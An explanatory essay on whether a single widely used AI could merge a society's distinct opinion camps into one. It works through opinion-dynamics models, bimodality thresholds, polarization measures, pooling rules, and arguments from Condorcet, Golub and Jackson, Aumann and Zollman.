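# Whether a dominant AI could collapse a plurality of opinions into one

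## Opinion distributions, how they form, and what counts as collapse

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they hear one another and take in information, and the resulting patterns of agreement and disagreement. On contested questions, people often fall into a few clusters whose members hold nearly the same position. Researchers have modelled this process mathematically since the 1970s, at first including only people's influence on one another and later adding mass media and online platforms. AI systems that answer questions, summarise the news and draft text are a recent addition. If a very large share of a population came to consult a single system, which could happen, or a few systems that give much the same answers, the clusters might merge into one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls a version of this "normative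 mode collapse" and counts it among the risks of a society in which everybody has a personal AI assistant.

Estimating how likely such a merger is requires evidence about persuasion, models of influence, and a clear definition of "merge." Several different changes in public opinion can look like a merger, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

### One question, two camps

*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, treats an opinion as a subjective view, as opposed to a statement whose truth does not depend on who holds it. Surveys record such views on a scale. For example, the European Social Survey asks whether European unification should go further, with answers from 0 ("already gone too far") to 10 ("go further"). Theorists mostly prefer a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

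Suppose a population splits on this question into two camps of equal size, one centred at 0.25 and the other at 0.75. Each camp has a bell-shaped (normal) spread with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds of its members are within 0.1 of its centre. These numbers are invented to keep the calculations easy. The opinion distribution gives the number of people who hold each position. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) formalizes the same idea as a weight attached to every position between 0 and 1. A local peak of the distribution is a mode, or in everyday language a camp. Pluralism on a question means that the opinion distribution has more than one mode.

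The average opinion in the example is 0.5, but almost nobody holds it. The distribution is about 9 percent as high there as at its two peaks. Real populations with similar averages can also differ widely in how spread out their opinions are. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) placed 1.14 million survey respondents on common scales, where one unit is the standard deviation among respondents worldwide. Israel and South Korea have nearly the same average on social liberalism, +0.08 and +0.10, but the standard deviation of opinion is 0.78 in Israel and 0.30 in South Korea.

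The same data give reason not to speak of a whole society's opinions collapsing. Iraq is at the 14th percentile of countries for division over social issues but at the 93rd for anti-elite sentiment, a mix of perceived corruption and distrust of institutions. In the median country, a person's social and economic positions are uncorrelated (−0.015), though in the United States the correlation reaches +0.70. Anyone claiming a collapse therefore has to specify the question, and in most countries a merger of opinions on one question would be little evidence of a merger on another.

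### When two groups make two peaks

A population made up of two groups does not always have a distribution with two peaks. The textbook example of two peaks is the height of men and women, which Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) tested in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* Two normal groups of equal size and equal standard deviation produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a bell curve bends downwards, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its centre, and upwards beyond that. If the centres are more than two standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upwards there and their sum has a valley. If the centres are closer, both curves bend downwards at the halfway point and their sum peaks there.

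American men and women in their twenties differ by 5.2 inches in average height. This is less than the sum of their two standard deviations, about 5.7 inches, so the combined distribution has one peak even though it contains two groups. The camps on European unification are five standard deviations apart, which is more than enough to produce two peaks.

Unequal camps must be farther apart than equal ones to produce two peaks. If both camps have the same standard deviation, a 60–40 split produces two peaks only when the camps' means are more than 2.44 standard deviations apart, and a 70–30 split only when they are more than 2.72 apart. Just past the threshold, the valley between the peaks is shallow. For equal camps, it becomes 36 percent lower than the peaks when the means are about three standard deviations apart. A real minority camp can therefore exist without a visible peak of its own,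 so counting peaks can miss camps.

False peaks are also a problem. Schilling and colleagues examine photographs of students lined up by height, several of which show two humps that the underlying distributions do not have. Rounding is part of the reason, since students seem to favour certain heights, such as six feet. One photograph from 1914 looks two-humped although every student in it is male. Surveys can produce false peaks in a similar way. Starnini and colleagues point out that many respondents apparently treat 5 as the midpoint of a political scale from 1 to 10, which has no whole-number midpoint. Someone unaware of this habit could easily mistake the cluster of answers at 5 for a new consensus in the centre.

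### What collapse is, and what only resembles it

Collapse means that two or more modes of the opinion distribution merge into one, so that no distinct minority peak remains. The two camps on European unification could collapse by meeting at 0.5, or by everyone at 0.75 moving to 0.25. The remaining peak need not be narrow, and the surviving opinion may be good or bad.

A shift instead changes the average opinion and leaves the disagreement the same, as when both camps move up the scale by 0.1, to 0.35 and 0.85. An experiment in which an AI moves its users' opinions on average is evidence of a shift, but it doesn't show how many camps remain. In a contraction, the camps move closer together, say to 0.4 and 0.6, and the spread within each camp shrinks in proportion, but there are still two camps.

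Contraction often comes with a fall in polarization, but opinions can become less polarized without becoming less plural. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* defines polarization as zero when everybody agrees and greatest when half the population is at 0 and the other half at 1. If those two halves move to 0.4 and 0.6, polarization falls sharply, but opinions have not collapsed into one. Many people would welcome that change, including people who would be horrified by a collapse.

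Wording can converge while opinions stay the same. If a supporter and an opponent of unification both have an assistant draft their letters to a newspaper, the letters may have the same structure, the same vocabulary and the same polite concession to the other side, even though neither writer has changed their mind. A study of the letters would then find convergence that a study of the votes would not. The letters might go on to change their readers' opinions, but that would need separate evidence.

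"Collapse" can also mean that a language model loses variety in its own outputs, which is easy to confuse with a loss of variety in people's opinions. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate how the people of a given country would answer survey questions. It uses "majority-default collapse" for a model that puts its probability on one answer when real respondents are spread over several. This is a serious defect when no answer has more than 60 percent support, as was true of 56.8 percent of the paper's question-country pairs. In one case, the most popular answer had the support of 30 percent of respondents, and a directly prompted model still concentrated on a single option. This kind of collapse occurs in the model's estimates and leaves the respondents as divided as they were. Whether narrow outputs go on to narrow the opinions of the people who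 read them is still an open question.

The last look-alike is bistability, which means that a population can settle in either of two states under the same conditions. Models in which people copy the majority they see often have this property. Such a population holds one opinion at a time, unlike a population with two camps, which holds two at once. For example, a chart of which side of the road countries drive on has two peaks, left and right, but practically everybody within each country agrees. If some influence removes one of the two possible states, the world has lost an alternative, but no camps have merged, because two camps never existed at the same time. Researchers can also mistake bistability for two camps when they plot the final averages of a hundred simulation runs, since the plot may have two peaks even though every run ended in near-unanimity.

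### How opinions form without AI: three rules

Most models of opinion formation are variations on a few update rules. The oldest of the three that matter most for collapse comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 described people as repeatedly averaging the opinions around them. If xᵢ(t) is the opinion of person i at time t, then

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where wᵢⱼ is the influence weight that person i gives to person j. The weights are never negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

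Under this rule a population ends in complete agreement if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through intermediaries. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, state a further technical condition, which excludes networks where opinions cycle, as when two people fully adopt each other's view every round and so swap views forever. Suppose the members of both camps on European unification give 90 percent of their weight to their own camp, spread evenly over its members, and 10 percent to the other camp. After one round each camp has shrunk to a single point, at 0.3 and 0.7. The distance between the camps then falls by a fifth every round, to 0.05 after ten rounds and below 0.01 after twenty. The two positions become one only in the limit, though by the twentieth round few people would treat them as different.

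As a description of contested questions this is not very satisfying. People have argued about European unification for decades and they have not converged. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a modification in 1990 that anchors each person in a starting view:

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(0) is the innate opinion, the position the person would hold without any outside influence, and sᵢ is stubbornness, the weight from 0 to 1 that the person keeps on it. With sᵢ = 0 for everybody the rule turns back into DeGroot's. In a connected population where everybody has some stubbornness and innate opinions differ, opinions settle down and disagreement lasts. If S is the diagonal matrix of the sᵢ, W the matrix of the weights and I the identity matrix, the resting point is

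x = (I − (I − S)W)⁻¹ S x(0)

If everyone has a stubbornness of 0.2, which is low, and listens equally to the whole population, the average stays at 0.5 and each person ends up one fifth of the way from 0.5 to their innate opinion. The camps settle at 0.45 and 0.55, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, so they are still five standard deviations apart.

If people give 90 percent of the social weight to their own camp, as before, the camps settle at about 0.36 and 0.64, again with a standard deviation of 0.02. The distance between the camps has nearly halved, from 0.5 to 0.28, but they are much more distinct than at the start. They are now 14 standard deviations apart, up from five, because social influence reduced the spread within each camp proportionally more than it reduced the distance between them.

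Lasting disagreement requires stubborn people on more than one side. If only one person keeps any weight on their innate opinion, a connected population ends up at that opinion, however small the weight.

The third rule lets people choose whom to hear. In bounded confidence models, which Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000 and Hegselmann and Krause in 2002, people listen only to those whose opinions are already close to their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version,

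xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over everybody with |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference a person will tolerate. Populations under such rules tend to break up into separate groups, as Tomašev and colleagues note in their summary of this work. The reason is easy to see once each camp has drawn together at its own centre. The camps are 0.5 apart. If ε is smaller than 0.5, nobody hears the other side and both camps last for ever. If ε is 0.5 or more, everybody hears everybody and the whole population lands on 0.5 in a single round.

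Pluralism under bounded confidence is very stable up to a point, and then it collapses all at once. A single person can be enough to cause the collapse. Suppose 500 people hold opinion 0.25, 500 hold 0.75 and one holds exactly 0.5, with ε = 0.3. The two camps cannot hear each other, so without the person in the middle they would never move. But both camps hear that person, who hears both equally and so stays put. Each round brings the camps about 0.2 percent closer to the centre. After 256 rounds they are within 0.3 of each other, and in the next round they merge.

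All three rules are modeling assumptions, and they differ in which outcome needs a special explanation. Under DeGroot averaging disagreement is temporary, so it needs explaining if it lasts, while under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule agreement needs explaining. The choice of rule therefore settles much of any argument about whether AI could collapse opinions.

### Moving everybody towards one point

Now let some influence, of whatever kind, move every member of the population a fraction a of the way towards one point v. A person at x goes to

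x′ = (1 − a)x + av

The distance between the camps becomes 0.5(1 − a), and the standard deviation of each camp becomes 0.1(1 − a). Both shrink by the same factor, so for every a below 1 their ratio stays at 5 and both peaks remain. The position of v on the scale affects only where the two peaks end up. The mixed population with stubbornness 0.2 was an example of this, with a = 0.8 and v = 0.5.

With a = 0.9 and v = 0.5, the camps stand at 0.475 and 0.525, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Mathematically, the distribution has only contracted. But on the European Social Survey's card, some 99 percent of both camps would tick 5, and the results would show a single peak. For most political purposes, it would be pedantic to call that population plural. The two camps still exist, though, and they would reappear in the survey if the pull stopped and people drifted back to their innate opinions.

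The perfect proportionality rests on the assumption that the pull shrinks all variation alike. That is unlikely to be true. People differ for reasons that no common influence touches, such as a bad week, a cousin in Brussels, or a particular reading of the question. Suppose such reasons add an independent random variation with a fixed standard deviation of 0.05 to everybody's position. The standard deviation within each camp is then

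√(0.1²(1 − a)² + 0.05²)

and it can never fall below 0.05, while the distance between the camps still goes to zero. By the two-standard-deviation rule, the peaks merge when

0.5(1 − a) ≤ 2√(0.1²(1 − a)² + 0.05²)

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives 0.21(1 − a)² ≤ 0.01, so 1 − a must be below about 0.218. The two peaks become one once a exceeds about 0.78.

The threshold depends on the size of the random variation. It is about 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.02 and about 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The valley between the peaks also becomes hard to see well before the threshold. At a = 0.625 it is 36 percent lower than the peaks, but at a = 0.75 it is less than 4 percent lower, which is too small a difference for an ordinary survey to detect.

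If the random variation is real variation in what people think, then beyond 0.78 there is one camp, broad and somewhat mixed in its origins. If it is survey error, people may still be in two camps that the survey can no longer distinguish. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that survey error makes up 35 to 40 percent of the raw variance within countries in their data.

The distinction between contraction and collapse also applies to the "normative mode collapse" of Tomašev and colleagues. In their model, social influence draws people towards their neighbours, and experience draws them towards the values that suit their own group's circumstances, which for two groups are +1 and −1. Let r be the strength of social influence divided by the strength of learning from experience. In the simplest version, with one member in each group and a link between them, the groups come to rest at 1/(1 + 2r) and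 −1/(1 + 2r). With r = 10, that is about 0.05 on either side of zero. The two groups meet only as r goes to infinity, which is also how the theorem is stated. For any finite r the result is severe contraction, and it becomes collapse only if the remaining gap is blurred away. The contraction comes from social influence and not from the pull of the AI assistants, which drops out at the resting point because circumstances in this part of the analysis do not change and each assistant's picture of its user catches up with the user.

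### Why measures of variety disagree

Nobody can observe the full opinion distribution directly, so researchers use various summary numbers. *SimPol* (2026) lists the senses of polarization that Bramson and colleagues distinguished in 2017, including the distance between the most extreme opinions, the statistical dispersion, the number of groups, the distance between group averages, the agreement inside each group and the balance of group sizes. The most common measure in the political literature is probably bimodality, the presence of two peaks, according to the same 2017 review, as quoted in *Quantifying Polarization* (2025).

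Counting the peaks in a chart to detect bimodality can lead to the same errors as in the height photographs. One alternative is kurtosis, which reflects how much of a distribution's variation comes from people far from the average. It is 3 for a bell curve and 1 for a population split evenly between two points, so a low value can be a sign of two camps. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (2017) follows earlier work by DiMaggio and colleagues in using variance to measure dispersion and kurtosis to measure bimodality. The table applies these measures to several versions of the population that disagrees about European unification.

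| Population | Variance | Distance between camps | Kurtosis | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: equal camps at 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Everybody moves 0.9 of the way to one point | 0.0007 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Everybody moves 0.8 of the way, with random variation of 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Stubbornness 0.2, 90 percent of social weight on own camp | 0.020 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 2 |
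| Nine in ten people join the camp at 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.50 | 5.4 | 2 |
| Nearly even spread over the whole scale, slightly higher in the middle | 0.083 | no camps | 1.8 | 1 |

Variance is the least reliable guide to collapse. In the table, the population with the smallest variance has two camps, while the one with the largest has none. A fall in variance shows that opinions have drawn closer together, but it proves that one mode remains only if variance reaches zero. Wu and colleagues use variance to measure variety in their analysis of platforms that learn from their users' opinions, and it is a reasonable choice for that purpose.

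Kurtosis is more reliable under contraction, because contraction doesn't change it, but it is misleading when the camps are unequal in size. When nine in ten people have joined the camp at 0.25, the remaining tenth still form a clear peak at 0.75, and the distance between the camps is the same as before. But the kurtosis is 5.4, well above that of a bell curve, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the second camp had gone.

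Peak counting has the opposite weakness of counting even tiny minorities as camps. A camp of one person in a hundred, five standard deviations from the majority, is still a local peak of the distribution, though it amounts to only ten respondents in a survey of a thousand. Anyone who counts camps has to set a minimum size, and that choice will be partly arbitrary. The choice is also political, because a camp that is about to disappear shrinks through these sizes first.

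These disagreements also appear in real populations. Ibrahim and colleagues ranked countries by spread, by bimodality, and by how far positions on different issues line up, and the three rankings were nearly independent. A report that an AI has made opinions "more similar" is therefore incomplete unless it gives at least the number of peaks, the share of people in each, and the distance between the peaks relative to their width.

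## The argument that a capable AI could outweigh a distributed belief process

A population's opinions come out of a process with many participants, and the case for collapse is that an AI could come to dominate that process. The case has four premises:

1. A population's beliefs draw on many contributions that are at least partly independent of one another.
2. One AI, or several that give similar answers, takes part in most of the exchanges through which those contributions spread.
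3. People give the AI more weight than they give one another.
4. The AI's influence accumulates faster than people's resistance to it.

The conclusion is that minority modes disappear. Much weaker premises would be enough for a shift or a contraction.

### Many contributors with small weights

Some markets come close to the first premise. *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* examines more than 50,000 users of an online platform where investors use real money to copy one another's trades. In its model, popularity serves as the users' prior, the starting estimate in a Bayesian calculation. The group can then reach accurate beliefs even though nobody carries out the calculation for it.

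Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 explains why many contributors can do better than a few. If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and each is independently right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. With larger groups, that figure gets even closer to 100 percent.

The model can also include an opinion leader who is right 80 percent of the time. Each voter copies the leader with probability q and otherwise votes on his or her own judgment. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability 0.6(1 − q). A very large electorate can overrule a mistaken leader only if this probability is above one half, which requires q to be below one sixth. When q is above one sixth, the majority of a very large electorate is right as often as the leader. At q = 0.25, copying makes each voter more accurate (65 percent, up from 60), which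 gives each of them a good reason to copy, but it makes the majority of the 101 voters less accurate (about 83 percent, down from 98).

A similar result holds for opinions on a continuous scale. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review models in which people repeatedly update on their neighbours' beliefs. The most replicated finding, they report, is that connected groups reach consensus, but that the consensus tracks the truth only if influence is sufficiently dispersed. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson gave the exact condition for DeGroot averaging in 2010. Let each person start at the truth plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which person i has the final influence weight πᵢ. These weights add up to 1 and satisfy

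πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ wᵢⱼ

so a person has influence to the extent that influential people listen to him or her. The variance of the error in the consensus is σ² Σ πᵢ². That sum is never larger than the largest πᵢ and never smaller than its square. The error therefore vanishes in a growing population if, and only if, the weight of the most influential member goes to zero.

A widely used AI would break this condition. Suppose each person gives weight g to the AI and spreads the rest evenly over the population, while the AI gives weight u to the population and 1 − u to its own position. The AI's weight in the consensus is then g/(g + u). If g and u are both 0.05, this weight is one half, regardless of the population's size. The people's errors average out, but half of the AI's error remains in the consensus. If u is zero, the AI's weight is 1, and a small g only delays convergence to the AI's position.

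An objection to applying these theorems is that real people's errors are not independent. People go to the same schools and watch the same broadcasts, so they share errors that averaging can't remove. An AI with different errors would then be useful. If the shared error has twice the standard deviation of the AI's error, and the two are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the AI four fifths of the weight. *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (2024) argues that AI scientists might reduce the overall bias of a research community whose human members have similar cognitive limits.

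The strength of this objection depends on whether the AI's errors are independent of human errors, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generative Emergent Communication* that a language model acquires its knowledge by reconstructing, from text, a picture of the world that human societies have already encoded in their language. If they are right, the model probably inherits many of our mistakes too. They concede that direct evidence for their hypothesis is limited.

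### Language as inference by a whole group

The first premise has a more ambitious version, in which the population literally performs an inference. Taniguchi (2024), in *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, proposed it as an account of how symbols arise. Predictive coding is a theory of the brain on which it constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its internal model to reduce the error. Collective predictive coding (CPC) extends the idea to groups. Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues (2025), in *System 0/1/2/3*, give its basic form as

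p(o, z, w) = p(w) ∏ₖ p(zₖ | w) p(oₖ | zₖ)

Here oₖ is what person k observes, zₖ is k's internal representation of it, and w is the shared system of symbols. The group has to infer a w that fits everyone's observations, although no one can see anyone else's internal representation. In *Beyond Individuals* (2025), Taniguchi even suggests that a group coupled by a language can count as a single entity performing the inference.

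The mechanism is a game. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, have two agents look at the same object from different angles. The speaker draws a word at random, with probabilities that reflect how well each word fits what the speaker perceives. The listener then accepts the word with probability

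r = min(1, P(z_L | w_S) / P(z_L | w_L))

where z_L is the listener's own perception of the object, w_S the speaker's word and w_L the word the listener has been using. If the new word fits the listener's perception at least as well as the old one, the listener always accepts it. If the perception is four times as probable under the old word, the listener accepts one time in four. The listener then updates his or her categories, and the two swap roles. Nobody tells either of them who was right.

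If this game is repeated often enough, it draws samples from the distribution over words that an observer with access to both minds would calculate. The proof is that the game uses the same acceptance rule as the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method of statistical sampling. In tests with images of handwritten digits and fruit, two artificial agents came to share words and categories, with results about as good as those of a centralized calculation.

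The theorem is about two agents naming an object that both can see, which is some way from a contested political question. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026) notes that there are experiments on whether human listeners accept words as the rule predicts, but accepting a word for a piece of fruit on a table is different from accepting an opinion on European unification. CPC is best taken as a precise model of one way belief could be distributed. It is useful here because each listener has a veto based on their own evidence, which looks like a protection against a dominant speaker.

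People who work on CPC come close to considering such a speaker several times. *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* warns that if certain groups or topics become too influential in a research community, exploration skews towards one region of the possible theories. But the problem it raises with AI scientists is nearly the opposite of collapse. Their internal representations might differ so much from ours that human listeners would reject most of their proposals, and agreement would come slowly.

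Hayashi and Sakamoto (2025), in *From Collective Predictive Coding to Human–AI Synergy*, show that shared symbols steer the members of a group like an external force. In the slides of a talk, *A New Mathematical Theory of Communication* (2025), Hayashi adds that this creates a risk of manipulation if somebody corrupts the shared representation. *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) defines plurality as a stable distribution of shared beliefs with several modes, and proposes AI agents to help maintain it. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, from a neighbouring programme, explicitly assumes a superintelligence with dominant influence and asks how humanity could adapt to it. None of these works models one AI that speaks to everybody, but the case is simple enough to work through.

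### What is left of a minority after pooling

Suppose a group assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 to three options, so its distribution has two peaks, and an AI assigns 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. An opinion pool is a rule that combines the two distributions into one. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean, which for two equal weights is the square root of the product, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A third rule multiplies the two distributions and rescales.

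| | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| AI | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 71.5% | 5.5% | 23% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| Multiplication | 98.8% | 0.2% | 1% |

The third option keeps 23, 9 or 1 percent, depending only on the pooling rule. Linear pooling suits cases where one of two sources is right and nobody knows which. Multiplication is correct if the two sources have independent evidence and no option was favoured at the start. Multiplying when the evidence overlaps counts the overlap twice, and logarithmic pooling with weights that add up to 1 is one way to avoid this.

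The third option still counts as a mode in every row because it stays above the second. Under multiplication it remains 4.5 times as high as the second, because the AI favours neither over the other. But a peak of 1 percent represents only a very small camp.

The naming game gives the same result as multiplication. Suppose a listener whose evidence supports three options in the proportions 45, 10 and 45 hears only from the AI. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that their theorem still holds when only one side speaks. When the listener holds the third option, the AI proposes the first 98 percent of the time, and the listener always accepts it because it fits the evidence as well as the third. In the long run, the listener holds the third option 1 percent of the time. The listener can veto proposals, but this does not protect someone whose own evidence is evenly balanced.

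Two features of the game count against collapse. First, repeating itself more often only gets the AI's listener to the same place sooner. Second, other speakers have a large effect. If one exchange in ten is with a person who always proposes the third option, that option's share rises from 1 percent to 11 percent.

A deeper problem with the pooling example is that a collective distribution of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 can describe two very different populations. Everyone may be torn between the first and third options, or most people may be certain but disagree about which option is right. Multiplying a person's distribution by the AI's shifts the odds between the first and third options by a factor of 98 in favor of the first. A person who starts with 90 percent on the third option and 5 percent on each of the others ends up with 84 percent on the first. A person who starts with 99 percent on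 the third and 0.5 percent on each of the others still has 67 percent on the third. If everyone who favors the third option is like this second person, the AI does not reduce their number.

The calculation shows how one undecided mind, or a committee that has to issue a single verdict, could lose its second option. It does not show that a divided society would lose its minority view, because that depends on how firmly the members of the minority hold it, and the collective distribution does not contain that information.

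### When many copies count as one voice

The second premise is well supported on reach. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) observe in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that a few models account for most use and now generate text for hundreds of millions of users. But much of that use must be for tasks like recipes and spreadsheets. Even an assistant that corrects the spelling in a letter about European unification takes part in the exchange without contributing an opinion.

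Even where it does contribute opinions, it is not obvious that a million conversations with one model amount to a single influence. For accuracy, the test is whether the errors are correlated. If n sources have errors of equal size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. A thousand answers with ρ = 0.5 are worth about two. With ρ = 0.9 they are worth 1.1. Someone who asks the same model ten times will probably realize that this is not ten opinions. Ten people who have each asked it once, and who then find to their satisfaction that they all agree, are less likely to realize it.

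For collapse, the test is whether the copies pull people in different camps towards the same position. A single program may give supporters of unification the arguments in favour and opponents the arguments against. Its enormous reach then does nothing to merge the camps, and might well drive them apart. Conversely, two programs from rival companies act as a single influence on any question to which they give the same answer, even if they arrived at it independently. Researchers can measure how similar different models' answers are, question by question. An update also alters all copies of a model at once, whereas a thousand human advisers change their minds one at a time.

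A subtler objection is that an AI trained on the writing of millions of people passes on their many small contributions rather than adding one large one. This would be right if the AI's position were the exact average of everybody's starting opinion, and Golub and Jackson's condition would then hold despite the AI's large weight. But Sourati and colleagues argue that the training data over-represent dominant languages and ideologies, and that training then favours frequent patterns and smooths over rare ones. Any part of the AI's position that comes from such distortions, or from its developer's decisions, is a single contribution with the AI's full weight. Even an exact average would harm pluralism, because it would pull both camps towards a middle position that almost nobody holds.

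### How much weight the AI needs

People seem least likely to defer to a machine on contested questions. Someone might let an assistant choose a route or interpret a tax form but still dismiss its views on immigration, because their own opinion on it is tied to their party, church or family. The third premise, that people give the AI more weight than they give one another, may therefore be false on these questions, where the argument depends on it.

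The reply is that the argument doesn't need the third premise, because the second already establishes most of what the third was meant to establish. Suppose a thousand people each give 2 percent of their weight to the AI and divide the other 98 percent evenly among 50 acquaintances. Each person then gives the AI about as much weight as one acquaintance, which seems a modest assumption. If each person is also an acquaintance of about 50 others, the weights that others give to any one person add up to about 1, while those given to the AI add up to 20. In a population of a million, the AI's total would be 20,000. The AI is therefore by far the most influential participant, even though no individual defers to it.

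That said, there are reasons to expect people to give an AI's opinion more weight than an acquaintance's. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes a form of leadership without coercion, in which people gradually align with whoever expresses strong and reliable predictions. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so a source that appears to have half your margin of error gets four fifths of the weight. But listeners can only judge a source by how certain it appears. Sourati and colleagues suspect that the fluency of language models leads users to overtrust their answers, and a model can be fluent without being accurate. How far AI actually moves people's opinions is a question for experiments.

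### Whether influence outruns resistance

The fourth premise rests on the intuition that small shifts in opinion accumulate. If each exchange moves a person 2 percent of the remaining distance towards the AI's position, a shift hardly anybody would notice, a hundred exchanges move that person 87 percent of the way.

Compounding of this kind assumes that people have no anchor. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, a person with stubbornness s returns some way towards the innate opinion after every exchange. For someone who hears only the AI and gives it weight g each time, the AI's share in the opinion where that person finally settles is

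(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

With a pull of g = 0.02 and stubbornness of s = 0.02, the AI's eventual influence is about one half. With s = 0.1, it is 15 percent. More exchanges do not change these figures, because influence adds up only until it balances resistance. The outcome depends on how large the pull is relative to the stubbornness. As a general claim, then, the fourth premise looks like the weakest of the four.

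The argument has some merit because the rule takes innate opinions as given, when they usually come from parents, teachers and friends. If those people formed their own views with an assistant's help, a child may start out closer to the AI's position than they did, and will be stubborn about that starting point. Opinions would then move toward the AI's position from one generation to the next, even though people within each generation resist it. This is speculation, since such assistants have not existed long enough for anyone to know whether it happens.

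Even an AI that has the most influence does not necessarily eliminate a camp, but an option can disappear permanently if nobody ever proposes it. *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* calls a theory that no scientist has any chance of proposing a "blind spot", and notes that this violates one of the conditions under which the group's inference converges on the right distribution. In the naming game, if the AI is the only speaker and gives an option a probability of exactly zero, listeners who leave that option never return to it. A few people who keep proposing the option to others are enough to keep it available, so the outcome again depends on the AI's share of exchanges.

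### When convergence is learning

If all four premises hold and two camps merge on the AI's position, the result would be good on some questions. Suppose people disagree about whether a vaccine causes an illness, and a well-informed source persuades the side that was wrong. One camp disappears because its members have learned something. Anyone who counts every lost camp as damage would need to explain why this case is harmful.

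If an adviser has all of my evidence and more, and reasons at least as well as I do, then I should adopt the adviser's probability for a claim once I hear it. A related theorem seems to rule out lasting disagreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Intuitively, if you keep your probability after hearing mine, that is evidence about what you have seen, and I have to take it into account.

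Neither result fits a population and its AI very well. People do not share a prior with one another, let alone with a language model. Training rewarded the AI for several things besides accuracy, so its answer to a user may not reflect the probability it actually assigns. The AI also often lacks evidence that its users have about their own town or work.

Agreement can also leave evidence unused. Suppose two people each see a different one of two coin tosses, and the question is whether the coins match. Each puts the probability of a match at one half, and each knows the other does too, so by Aumann's standard they agree. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer. A population that has converged on an AI's verdict could likewise agree while much of what its members know goes unshared.

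John Stuart Mill wanted disagreement to last for a different reason. In a passage that Sourati and colleagues quote, he wrote that nobody comes close to fully understanding a subject without listening to "persons of every variety of opinion". He argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that hearing opposing arguments from one's own teachers is not enough, and that one has to hear them from people who believe them. By this standard, even an AI that explains all sides fairly could not replace the people who hold a minority view.

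Kevin Zollman modeled this worry mathematically in 2010, under the name transient diversity. In his models, scientists choose between a familiar treatment and a new one, use whichever they currently think is better, and see the results of the colleagues they are connected to. Fully connected communities agree sooner, but they settle on the worse treatment more often. An example with five clinics shows why. The old treatment cures 50 percent of patients and the new one 55 percent, and each clinic tries the new one on ten patients. If the clinics send all fifty results to one adviser, and all abandon the new treatment when fewer than half of the patients recover, they lose the better treatment about 20 percent of the time and stop collecting the data that would have corrected the mistake. If each clinic applies the same rule to its own ten patients, it has a 26 percent chance of wrongly abandoning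 the treatment, but all five do so only about once in 800 cases. The adviser has better evidence than any single clinic but does more harm, because all the clinics act on its verdict at once.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in 2017 that this effect appears only in a fairly small range of Zollman's model, where the treatments are hard to tell apart. Hemmatian and colleagues report a similar pattern in experiments and simulations of group problem-solving. Densely connected groups do best on easy problems, because good solutions spread quickly, while sparser networks do better on hard problems, where there are many tempting second-best answers. Too much diversity also produces friction without producing more solutions. As the word "transient" implies, Zollman wants the losing camp to last until there is enough evidence to settle the question, and then disappear.

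People are justified, then, in converging on an AI's answer if that answer would have been different had the facts been different, if the AI has taken in the dissenters' evidence, and if someone could still find out that the answer was wrong. An accurate AI may well meet the first condition, but the third becomes harder to meet as more people agree.

The argument so far, including the jury theorem, Golub and Jackson's condition and Aumann's theorem, assumes a truth that is the same for everybody. It is at least disputed whether questions of value have one, and whether anybody could be an expert on it. Some philosophers think that there are moral truths and that a careful reasoner could get closer to them than the rest of us. Even they would have trouble showing that a given AI had done so, because no later observation would provide a check, as the patients' recovery does for the clinics.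 A voter who prefers national independence to prosperity has not made an error that better information would correct.

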